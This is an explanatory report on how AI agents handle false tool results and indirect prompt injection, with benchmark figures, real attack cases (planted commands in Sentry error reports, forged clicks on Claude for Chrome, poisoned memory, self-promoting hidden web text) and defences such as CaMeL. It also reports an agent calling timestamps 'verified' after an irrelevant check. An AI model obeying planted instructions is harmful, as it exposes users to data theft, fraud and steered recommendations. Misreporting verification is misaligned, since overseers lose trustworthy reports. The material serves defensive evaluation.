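| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code runner: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code runner: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

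The Compare instruction reduced adoption the most in search and summaries, but it also reduced accuracy the most. Most of the accuracy loss in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. It received far fewer altered results than usual under this instruction, which suggests it often stopped searching and answered from memory. The instructions changed what models searched for, so the table compares slightly different sets of questions. On questions where the model received the false answer both with and without the instruction, Compare lowered adoption in search by 5.3 points and Verify lowered it by 4.0.

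Verify is the better default, since it did not measurably reduce accuracy. The test also made checking difficult. Each altered search result contained the false answer and no detectable trace of the right one, follow-up searches were altered the same way, and the code runner applied the same error every time. A model that checked a result with the same tool could only get the false result again. Verify might do better with a second, independent source, although this experiment cannot show by how much. The source also has to cover the point in doubt. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the evidence was spatially implausible, but Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that does not assess spatial plausibility and then reported the timestamps as verified.

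Disclose looks weak in the table partly because an answer that repeats the false value counts as an adoption even if it adds a clear warning. An answer with the warning still serves the traveller much better than one without it.

A tool provider could attach a label to each result. The researchers labelled false search results and told the models to consider the labels. A label of low reliability reduced adoption of the false results from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a label of high reliability left it at 74.9%. Naming the source made little difference, with adoption at 72.2% for results labelled Reuters and 72.0% for Reddit. When the researchers left out the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant effect on average. They labelled only false results, so the experiment does not show how much a wrongly applied "low" label would reduce accuracy. The booking company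 also has little reason to mark its own listings as unreliable.

Small-scale further training did no better. The researchers tested four training methods on three models. The most consistent, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of replies to the same false result and rewards it for preferring the reply that resists. It lowered adoption of false results in all three models, by 4.7, 1.4 and 1.1 percentage points, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points or less. Training on examples of good behaviour sometimes made a model worse. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained on 258 successful runs, 64 of which involved resisting a false result, its adoption rose from 68.8% to 78.6% and its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 85.6%. An assistant's maker could train on far more data, so these results are weak evidence of what makers could achieve.

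The last remedy, steering, changes the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. In all three models tested, a simple classifier could use these numbers to tell almost perfectly whether the model had accepted a correct code result or a false one. The models therefore carry some trace of the error even when they repeat it, but using that trace to correct them is harder. In 100 test problems, a mild push lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on them from 23% to 29%, without reducing its accuracy on correct results. A push four times as strong lowered adoption to 3%, but the model then got only 10% of the problems right even with correct results. With Gemma-4-31B, the mild push lowered adoption by 3 points but also lowered accuracy on false results by 10 points. Deployers who reach a model through its maker's interface usually can't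 steer it.

### When the model knows nothing about the subject

Most of what the agency's assistant looks up is not in its memory, so the override rate doesn't apply and the model can only compare the result with other results. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 research tasks about business records, such as finding which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. No single truthful document gives the answer, but two separate sets of records each lead to it. The test then adds one ordinary-looking report that states a wrong answer outright.

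That one document sharply lowered the scores of the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. Each model switched to the planted answer on between 72.6% and 98.1% of the tasks it had solved without the document. The true records were still available, and GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one in all 100 tasks. But it searched less, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45.

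This is the opposite of what happened with the code runner, where wrong results led to more calls. The most likely reason is that the model can check a sum itself, but has nothing to check a supplier's name against until it has put the records together. A false refund term is more like the supplier's name, because it gives the assistant no reason to look further.

The false report's apparent source and tone somewhat affected whether GPT-5.4 followed it. Among tasks it had solved before, the model followed a trade publication in 84.0% and an official audit report in 82.7%, but a hesitant, anonymous forum post in only 54.3%. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised its accuracy from 12% to 28%. More specific instructions to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised accuracy to 67% and 64%. The researchers wrote these knowing what kind of error the model would face, so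 a deployer who doesn't know that should expect a smaller gain. When they gave the model all the records at once, it got 91% right despite the false report, so it could do the reasoning and failed mostly because it stopped searching too soon.

The agency should therefore give the assistant the underlying record where there is one. If the booking tool can return the hotel's full cancellation terms as well as a yes-or-no refund field, the assistant can check the field against the terms, although both may come from the same faulty database.

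### Whether a bad tool is worse than none

A drop in accuracy shows that false results do harm, but not whether the assistant would have done better without the tool. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the same assistant with faithful results, with misleading results, and with calls that returned no evidence. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with faithful results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones. The score measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer. A small model got 83% of its sums right with a working calculator, 52% with no results and 14% with a faulty calculator.

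Most of those misleading results were paragraphs from the wrong pages, which made the test severe. When the misleading paragraphs came from pages related to the question instead, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no results. When only the first result was wrong and later ones were right, it scored 39.1, close to the 44.8 it scored when all the results were faithful. One bad result therefore does much less damage than a tool that stays wrong. A booking database with an outdated entry, for example, gives the assistant the same wrong result every time until someone corrects the entry.

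The same experiment shows that rejecting suspect results has a limit. The model must then answer from memory, which helps only if its memory is good. Asking the tool again and accepting only consistent answers helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but made Llama-3.1-8B worse. GPT-4o was the only commercial model in the study and is old by now, so the exact scores matter less than the comparison with giving the model no tool results, which any deployer can repeat. The model can't know tonight's room prices from memory, so if the agency's assistant rejects a price result, it should say that it cannot confirm the price.

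Stronger models do not reliably solve the problem. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on tasks with failed calls, missing data, wrong facts and misleading content from tools, and separately with confusing requests from users. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, and faulty tools lowered it more than confusing requests did. In most settings, models that reason at length before answering were less robust than those that don't. They often treated the faulty data as meaningful and built an argument to explain it. Yang and colleagues, however, found that reasoning made two Qwen models less likely to adopt plausible errors with each of the three tools tested. Larger models also generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. The results may partly differ because *AgentNoiseBench* measures success at a whole task, while Yang and colleagues measure repetition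 of a single false value.

*When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports a gloomier result. It gave AI agents a graph neural network, a model that classifies items by their links to other items, and found that they adopted its output wholesale. Agents built on stronger models did so even more completely, and passed up better answers they could have reached on their own. The study covers one kind of specialised tool and openly available models, but it suggests that deployers shouldn't expect the next model upgrade to make agents more sceptical of their tools.

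### Tools that behave well until the last step

In all of these tests, the tool is wrong from the start or at random. A hostile provider could instead return good results for a while and cause harm only when it matters. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this case. It measures whether a harmful final action goes through, so its figures cannot be compared with adoption rates, but it concerns the same misplaced trust in a tool's output.

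The researchers adapted the test's 1,970 episodes from five existing collections of tasks. In each episode, the assistant makes three trial calls to an unfamiliar tool and then proposes a final action, such as exporting a shared document. The harmful tools look almost normal during the trial calls and do damage only if the final call meets a hidden condition. Each harmful case has a harmless twin with the same task and outward interface, but with the missing safeguard, such as a review step, restored. Without the twins, a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

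Most defences failed on one side or the other:

| Defence | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Three existing defences | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Simple statistical classifier, trained on the test's own cases | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| VISTA-Guard, best version | 4.2% | 5.0% |

Yan and colleagues' own system, VISTA-Guard, turns the trial calls into a short list of warning signs, such as mismatched identifiers. A trained language model then uses this list to judge the final action. The history of trial calls was essential, since with one of the models, a version that saw only the final action blocked 89.0% of the harmless cases.

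The comparison favours VISTA-Guard, because the researchers trained it on cases from the same collection, while the existing defences had no such training and were designed for other threats. On tools from families that were not in its training data, it let through 2.4% of harmful actions but blocked 25.5% of harmless ones. An agency would soon switch off a defence that refused one legitimate booking in four. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they constructed the episodes rather than collecting them from real use, that three trial calls are a short history, and that a real system could have options besides allowing or refusing an action, such as asking the user.

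In one side experiment, GPT-5.4 received the record of the trial calls in 170 further episodes and was asked to judge the final action. After one or two trial calls, it blocked nothing. After three, it blocked 56.5% of the harmful actions and 29.4% of the harmless ones. A couple of successful test bookings therefore give a deployer reviewing a new tool only weak evidence that it is safe.

None of these tools needs to give the assistant an instruction. Planted instructions call for a separate test.

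### How often real tools are wrong

Every figure so far describes what happens after a tool returns something false. None of the studies measures how often ordinary tools do that. Wang and colleagues come closest, because they took their types of fault from records of real interactions. But they then tuned the faults to lower a strong model's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable, so their 20.8% is not an estimate of everyday losses.

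The missing number, the tool's error rate, matters a good deal because the same assistant could be acceptable with one provider but not with another. Suppose the booking tool is wrong about refunds for 1 room in 200 and the assistant repeats 68% of such errors. Then 34 in 10,000 of its refund answers are false for this reason. If the tool is wrong for 1 room in 20, the figure is 340 in 10,000.

Whether a remedy is worth using also depends on the error rate. In Yang and colleagues' search test, the Compare instruction lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when results were correct and reduced adoption of false results by 5.3 points. If every prevented adoption becomes a correct answer, which is a generous assumption, and all mistakes are equally harmful, Compare helps overall only when more than about 38% of search results are false, and no deployer would keep a tool that unreliable. The threshold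 is lower when a false answer does far more harm than a missed correct one, as with a non-refundable booking. Verify does much better by this calculation because its effect on accuracy when results were correct was too small to distinguish from zero.

The test conditions differ from daily use in other ways too. In the search test, nothing contradicted the false answer, whereas a real search often returns pages that disagree. The models ran with short, plain instructions and without the extra checks that a finished product may have, and newer models have come out since. These differences could make the rates higher or lower for a particular assistant.

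A deployer can fill much of this gap itself. The agency has past bookings whose refund terms it later confirmed, so it can count how often the tool was wrong. It can also take a hundred of those bookings and, in a test environment, ask the assistant the same questions when the tool returns the correct result, a wrong refund term or no result. For each condition, it should record how often the assistant answered correctly, repeated the wrong term or warned the traveller. The run with correct results is the easiest to forget, but without it the agency could choose an assistant that treats every hotel's refund terms as unreliable.

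## Testing whether the assistant obeys instructions hidden in results

A false refund term in a hotel listing can mislead the assistant about refunds and not much else. With indirect prompt injection, the assistant obeys the text as well as believing it, so a sentence in the same listing can make it do anything it is able to do, such as sending the traveller's itinerary to a stranger through a connected email tool.

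Factual knowledge gives an assistant little protection against planted instructions. In the override tests, a model that could recall the right answer had some chance of rejecting the wrong one. But a planted instruction need not contain anything false, so the assistant may have no fact to check it against. It has to recognise that the instruction came from a hotel and that a hotel has no authority to instruct it.

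Researchers had discussed prompt injection since 2022, but mostly the direct kind, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Greshake and colleagues gave the first full account of the indirect kind in *Not What You've Signed Up For* in February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT. They showed that when an assistant fetches web pages or email, an attacker can give it instructions through that content without ever using the assistant. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems, and listed possible harms including stolen data, fraud and manipulated answers.

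### How a test is built

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo, a widely used test. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, and gives the assistant tools for each. Every scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with an instruction planted in something the assistant will read while doing the task. For example, the user might ask for a hotel within a budget, while a review of one hotel contains an instruction to email someone. Afterward, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the assistant finished the user's task and whether it followed the planted instruction.

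These checks give three measures:

- Usefulness without attack is the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completes when nobody has planted anything.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which it does what the planted text asks.

Suppose an assistant completes 80 of 100 tasks when the results are clean. The testers then repeat the 100 tasks with an instruction planted in each. The assistant obeys 15 of the instructions, and in 10 of those runs it also does what the user asked, so a real user would probably notice nothing. In 62 runs it does the user's task and ignores the planted text. In the other 23 it does neither, perhaps because it stopped when it found the suspicious text. Its usefulness is 80% without attack and 62% under attack,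 and the attack success rate is 15%. As in the tests with false results, an assistant can achieve a low rate by ignoring its tools, so the attack success rate should be reported with the other two measures.

A program can easily check whether an email was sent, but it is harder to determine whether a planted sentence tipped a recommendation towards Hotel A, since the assistant might have recommended A anyway. A tester has to ask the same question several times with the planted text and several times without it, then compare the answers. Most of the published figures below concern harmful actions, so they cover the hotel case only indirectly.

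### What fixed tests miss

A fixed set of attacks becomes a weaker test over time, because developers learn to block those attacks while real attackers write new ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured this effect on an assistant built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

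CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the assistant's surroundings. A deployer who had seen only the first figure would have thought the model far safer than it was.

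The choice of planted task also matters. CAISI tested five tasks and found an average success rate of 57%, but the rates for individual tasks were well above and below that. Sending a stranger a harmless email does little damage. Running a malicious program could give an attacker control of the user's computer, and that attack succeeded often. Stealing and then deleting the user's files succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because one success would do so much harm. An agency given only an average should therefore ask which tasks it covers.

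Competitions are another source of new attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted a public one where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. With that many attempts, a single success is weak evidence of how likely an attack is to work. The differences between models are more useful to a deployer. They were large and did not simply follow capability, so the most capable model may not be the most resistant.

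Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but generally not the reverse. An agency that tests a strong model with a few attacks known from older or weaker models will therefore learn very little about it. Gray Swan gives AI companies the attacks on their own models so that they can train defences, but holds back part of the data for later tests. Otherwise, a good score could just mean that the model had seen the attacks before.

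### How success grows with repeated attempts

A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. When CAISI tried each of its five planted tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Attacks on later models also succeed more often with repeated attempts, though from a lower starting rate. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan test, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse when it operated a computer through the screen. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card (the maker's report on its tests), put the success rate without safeguards at 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

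If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts, not far from the measured 33.6%, but 99% after a hundred, much more than the measured 63%. The most likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. A deployer therefore can't calculate the long-run risk from the single-attempt rate and needs a rate measured over many attempts.

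Hotel A writes its description once, but the assistant reads the planted text every time a traveller's search brings up the hotel, and each reading is another attempt. At a success rate of 0.1% per reading, 50,000 searches a month would mean 50 successes. A published rate is an average over many attacks, though, so a particular text could work far more often or never.

### Rates for current models

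Detailed figures for Claude Fable 5.1 appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. The model is already one version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November. The card covers several tests, and the results are very far apart:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Where the attacks came from | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeeded with extra safeguards |
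|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed set, 37 scenarios | Earlier public competitions | 0.1% | 1.0% chance of a success within 15 attempts | Not tested |
| Operating a computer through the screen | An attacker trained on the test scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | Attacks written against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Coding | An attacker trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
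| Coding | A stronger attacker, trained for longer | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |

Both coding tests use the same 40 scenarios and allow 200 attempts at each. The attacker is Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan. The stronger version was trained on a more varied set of attacks, which raised the success rate about sixfold.

Anthropic treats the stronger attacker as a stress test because that attacker trained on the same scenarios it was scored on. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts raise the chance of discovery. That is a fair point about an assistant inside one company, but it is weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy the product and practise on it unobserved.

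The 56.87% also reflects two models combined, because a safeguard passes any request that appears to concern hacking from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, it passed on about 64% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these may have been easier to resist, since the safeguard chose which requests it answered. The combined figure is the relevant one for a deployer because customers get both models.

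The extra safeguards in the last column include software that inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the harder coding test, they cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the safeguards. They would therefore do very little to stop an attacker who gets two hundred tries, though they would help a great deal if the attacker had only one.

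Results for other Claude models in the same test again show that newer and larger models aren't always safer. Without the extra safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 and 19.47% on Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Letting the model reason at length before acting lowered the attacker's success rate on Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but slightly raised it on Opus 5.

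The part of the fixed set closest to the travel agency's case is the one in which the assistant calls tools. Attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.0% there, even with 15 attempts, against 0.3% in coding and 4.1% when it operated a screen. That is encouraging, but Anthropic reports no tests with a trained attacker for ordinary tool calls. It does report them for coding and screen control, and in coding the trained attacker made a very large difference. The fixed set is also designed to detect irreversible harm, such as stolen data or unintended payments, so it does not cover a hotel that only wants the assistant to recommend it.

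### Which figures can be compared

Comparisons are safest within one test. On Gray Swan's fixed set, with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for the earlier Fable 5. The best result outside Anthropic was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other models were between 24% and 53%. Gaps that wide probably reflect real differences between the products, but not necessarily between the models themselves, because the Claude models ran with some of Anthropic's general safeguards on, while Gray Swan reached the others through their public services, which may have their own safeguards.

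Many attacks in the set come from competitions in which people tailored them to particular models, so those models tend to score worse. Anthropic therefore leaves out the models that competitors targeted. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining models all face attacks written for other models.

Comparing results across system cards is riskier because the test changes. The attack success rate after ten attempts was 33.6% for Opus 4.5 and 0.7% for Fable 5.1, but those figures come from different versions of the test. The latest update alone added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and counted answers from the older fallback model for the first time. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it. The drop from 4.9% for Fable 5 to 0.7% for Fable 5.1 after ten attempts is much better evidence of progress, because both models were tested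 on the same set.

The documents that AI companies publish hardly allow a comparison between them. VentureBeat listed what four companies had disclosed by mid-2026. Anthropic used outside tests from Gray Swan and an internal browser test. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included an internal test of connectors. Google split its reporting between a model card and a separate safety report, and Meta had no such card for a closed model. An agency choosing between two companies needs results from a test that was run on both.

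A low attack success rate also doesn't show that a model checks what it reads for errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic on Gray Swan's set, yet it repeated 41.1% of the plausible search errors in Yang and colleagues' tests. The two tests differ too much to compare their rates directly, but a model can be fairly good at refusing instructions hidden in results and still repeat false claims in them.

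### Planted instructions on the open web

Laboratory tests can't show how many people are planting instructions, so researchers have to search for the instructions themselves. In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of known injections. Google's model Gemini then judged whether the text looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed what remained. Most of the first matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

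The real cases included pranks that change an assistant's tone, notes from site owners on how to summarise their pages, and attempts to keep AI systems away. Some businesses had planted text to make assistants promote them over competitors, and at least one of these texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Attempts to steal data or delete files were few and crude. Google mostly saw individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

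Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands, and it doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. It counts only theft and destruction as "malicious", so the 32% probably leaves out self-promotion, which is Hotel A's category. The scan also missed most social media and any injection with unfamiliar wording. It is good evidence that people are attempting injections and that most of them aren't yet very skilled, but it doesn't show how many of the pages an agency's assistant reads are affected.

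*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the team's own monitoring. It describes malicious sites with planted text meant to trigger unauthorised payments, leak information, delete data or raise a phishing page's ranking. The team counted 22 techniques for building and hiding such text. In its most notable case, first reported in December 2025, a page selling glasses with a fake discount and fabricated comments contained hidden text meant to get an automated advertising reviewer to approve the page.

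Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working advertising reviewer. It rates an attack's severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see whether the attack worked. An attempt to delete a company's data counts as critical even if every assistant that read the page ignored it. Hotel A's text would probably count as high severity, because its purpose is direct financial gain.

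Google's and Unit 42's accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Google searched an archive of the general web for familiar phrases and reported what was typical, while Unit 42 looked for malicious sites and wrote about the worst. Forcepoint, another security company, published live cases in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell protection, and Google sells assistants, so each has some interest in how serious the problem looks. None of the three measured how often an assistant obeyed hidden instructions.

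### Attacks on working products in 2026

In June 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security firm, published an attack on coding assistants through Sentry, a tool that collects error reports from running software. Outsiders can send reports to Sentry, and Tenet sent some containing commands that looked like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked the assistant to fix open errors, it fetched the reports through an MCP connector and carried out the commands. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, gives Tenet's own success rate as 85% across popular assistants including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet confirmed the weakness on more than 100 real targets and found 2,388 organisations that an attacker could reach, though this doesn't mean that anyone had attacked them.

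This attack succeeds 85% of the time, yet a leading model resisted every tool-based attack in Gray Swan's fixed set. The models may differ, and Tenet shaped its attack to one tool, but the task probably matters more. A developer who asks an assistant to fix the errors in a list wants it to act on what the list contains. Repair advice is unsurprising in such a list, so a planted command barely stands out. The assistants followed the planted commands even when their instructions warned them to ignore untrusted data.

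The travel agency would face the same difficulty if a traveller asked its assistant to "do whatever the hotel needs to confirm my booking". That request gives the hotel's message some of the traveller's authority, and the assistant has to work out how much. The agency can avoid much of this difficulty by having the assistant report what the hotel asks for and wait for the traveller to agree.

In July, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026) begins *AI agent security* with one of these, Manifold Security's attack on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. Manifold found that the extension didn't check whether clicks were genuine, so another installed extension could fake a click to start Claude's built-in tasks and have it read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity,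 and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude would then read their data silently.

A forged click made the request appear to come from the user, so this isn't strictly injection through a tool result. Even a model that ignored every planted sentence would have been exposed, because it had no reason to doubt the request. Attack success rates for a model don't measure faults like this in the software around it, so a deployer also needs an ordinary security review.

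The July attacks also included poisoned memory, in which planted content gets into the information an agent stores for later use. A test that scores a single conversation would miss this. If the travel agency's assistant keeps notes on each customer, a sentence from Hotel A's listing could end up in them and affect a booking months later, when Hotel A is no longer in the results. The tester would have to start a new conversation after the planted text is gone from the results and check whether the assistant still behaves normally.

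These reports come from researchers who found a weakness and published it, as others did in 2025 with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. None of them describes a criminal who profited, which fits Google's finding that attackers on the open web had not yet adopted the advanced methods. Google expects this to change because assistants can now do more, which makes them more worth hijacking, and because attackers have begun to automate their work.

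### What a deployer can test for itself

An agency can test an assistant without writing its own attacks. CAISI has published its improved version of AgentDojo, and Gray Swan has released its scenarios and scoring system with a small sample of attacks. The agency should run them in a test environment on the finished product, with the product's own instructions and safeguards and the tools the agency plans to connect.

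The agency should record how useful the assistant is with and without an attack, alongside the attack success rate, and report the results for each planted task separately. The published kits mainly test for harmful actions, so the agency also needs to compare the hotels the assistant recommends when listings are clean with those it recommends when listings have been altered. If the assistant asks the traveller before it acts, the tester should note whether the question makes clear what the assistant is about to do.

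If the assistant obeys none of 100 planted instructions, its true rate on attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that read 50,000 altered listings would obey 1,500 of them. If it obeyed none in 1,000 runs, the limit would fall to about 0.3%, but only for the kinds of attack tested, and CAISI's new attacks succeeded about seven times as often as the best of the old ones. The agency should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or adds a tool, using newer attacks if it can get them.

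## Tracking where content came from and limiting what it can cause

Even an assistant that does well in tests will sometimes obey a planted instruction, so the agency also has to limit the damage. It can choose a model that is harder to fool, and it can set up the surrounding software so that a hotel's text cannot cause a payment even if it fools the model. The second approach relies on provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what the software has done to it since.

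### Measures in and around the model

The easiest measure is to mark outside text, for example with delimiters, and tell the model to treat it as data. Microsoft writes in a guide to its toolkit for building agents that such warnings lower the success rate of known attacks but don't guarantee protection against new ones. A warning of this kind did not protect the coding assistants in the Sentry attack.

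Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source, as OpenAI does with its chain of command. This training probably explains much of the best models' current resistance, but it works less well against a practised attacker, as the coding tests of Claude Fable 5.1 showed.

Filters are separate software, often a second model, that screens tools, results or proposed actions. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that, before work starts, removes every tool the task doesn't need. It cut successful injections against an assistant built on GPT-4o from 152 to 20. Sequeira and Iqbal had a model judge each proposed action. With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs, but with an untuned prompt the figures were 75.5% and 82.0%.

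Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that determined attackers have defeated many of these defences. The defences are still worth having because they stop careless attacks with few drawbacks, but each leaves the decision to a model that the attacker's text may influence. Shi and colleagues find that published defences concentrate on an agent's beliefs and plans and neglect what the system then permits it to do.

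### Labels and how they spread

Provenance tracking adapts information-flow control, a method Denning set out for ordinary computer systems in 1976. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes it in three steps: label the data, pass the labels on to anything derived from it, and check the labels before acting.

A label has two parts. Integrity records whether an outsider could have written the content, and confidentiality records who may read it. Hotel A's listing is untrusted because the hotel's staff can write anything in it, and public because anyone can look it up. The traveller's request is trusted, and only the traveller and the agency may read it.

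When the software computes something new from two pieces of content, the result's label takes the stricter value of each part of their labels. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), where ℓ is the label and ⊔, called the join, combines two labels in this way. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who could read both sources may read the result. For example, a comparison of hotels that draws on both the request and the listing is untrusted, and only the traveller and the agency may read it.

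In Microsoft's example, Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya with unreleased sales figures and another from Marco, who is curious about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The software stops the assistant from sending that reply to Marco, even though no attack has taken place.

Costa and colleagues describe two rules that cover most cases. The assistant may take a consequential action only if the decision and its details come from trusted content, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Ordinary code compares the labels without reading the hotel's text, so its wording can't change the outcome. The tracking misses indirect leaks, so someone who can see which tools the assistant calls may still infer a little about private data.

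Language models make the middle step difficult. Nobody can tell exactly which part of a model's input led to which part of its output, so the software has to give the output the strictest label attached to anything the model has read. Once the model reads a single hotel description, the rest of the conversation is untrusted and the first rule blocks every consequential tool.

### CaMeL

Two years before CaMeL, Willison proposed a way around this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A "privileged" model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A second, "quarantined" model reads the outside text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without seeing their contents.

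Under this design, an attacker could no longer choose the assistant's actions but could still corrupt a value that an action used. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, text planted in those notes can make the quarantined model return a different address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking every value. Willison explains the system in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose the agency has added a payment tool, the traveller asks the assistant to book the cheapest refundable room and pay the deposit, and Hotel A's listing names a bank account for deposits. The request would go through CaMeL like this:

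1. The privileged model reads the traveller's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any listing yet, so no listing can add a step.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The quarantined model reads the listings and returns values in a fixed format, such as a price, a yes or no for refunds, and an account number.
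4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and its permitted readers. The account number came out of the listing, so it stays untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such systems, works through the same point with an address taken from an email, where the "taint follows the value".
5. Before the payment, a short function called a policy looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

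*CaMeLoT* (2026), by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, describes a suitable policy that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. Under this policy, CaMeL blocks the payment to the account in the listing without checking whether the account is fraudulent. It would also block a payment to Hotel A's real account.

The agency can solve the recipient problem by paying an account it has on file under its contract with the booking company. The amount is harder to deal with because the €420 also comes from the listing. A rule this strict would block every hotel payment until a trusted person, most naturally the traveller, confirms the price.

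Nikolaou and colleagues also do some of the checking before the program runs. Their software turns the plan into a map of every path the program could take and tests the rules on each one. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and can repair the plan before making any tool calls. The method can't determine how many times a loop will repeat, so it has to allow for every possibility and sometimes rejects safe plans.

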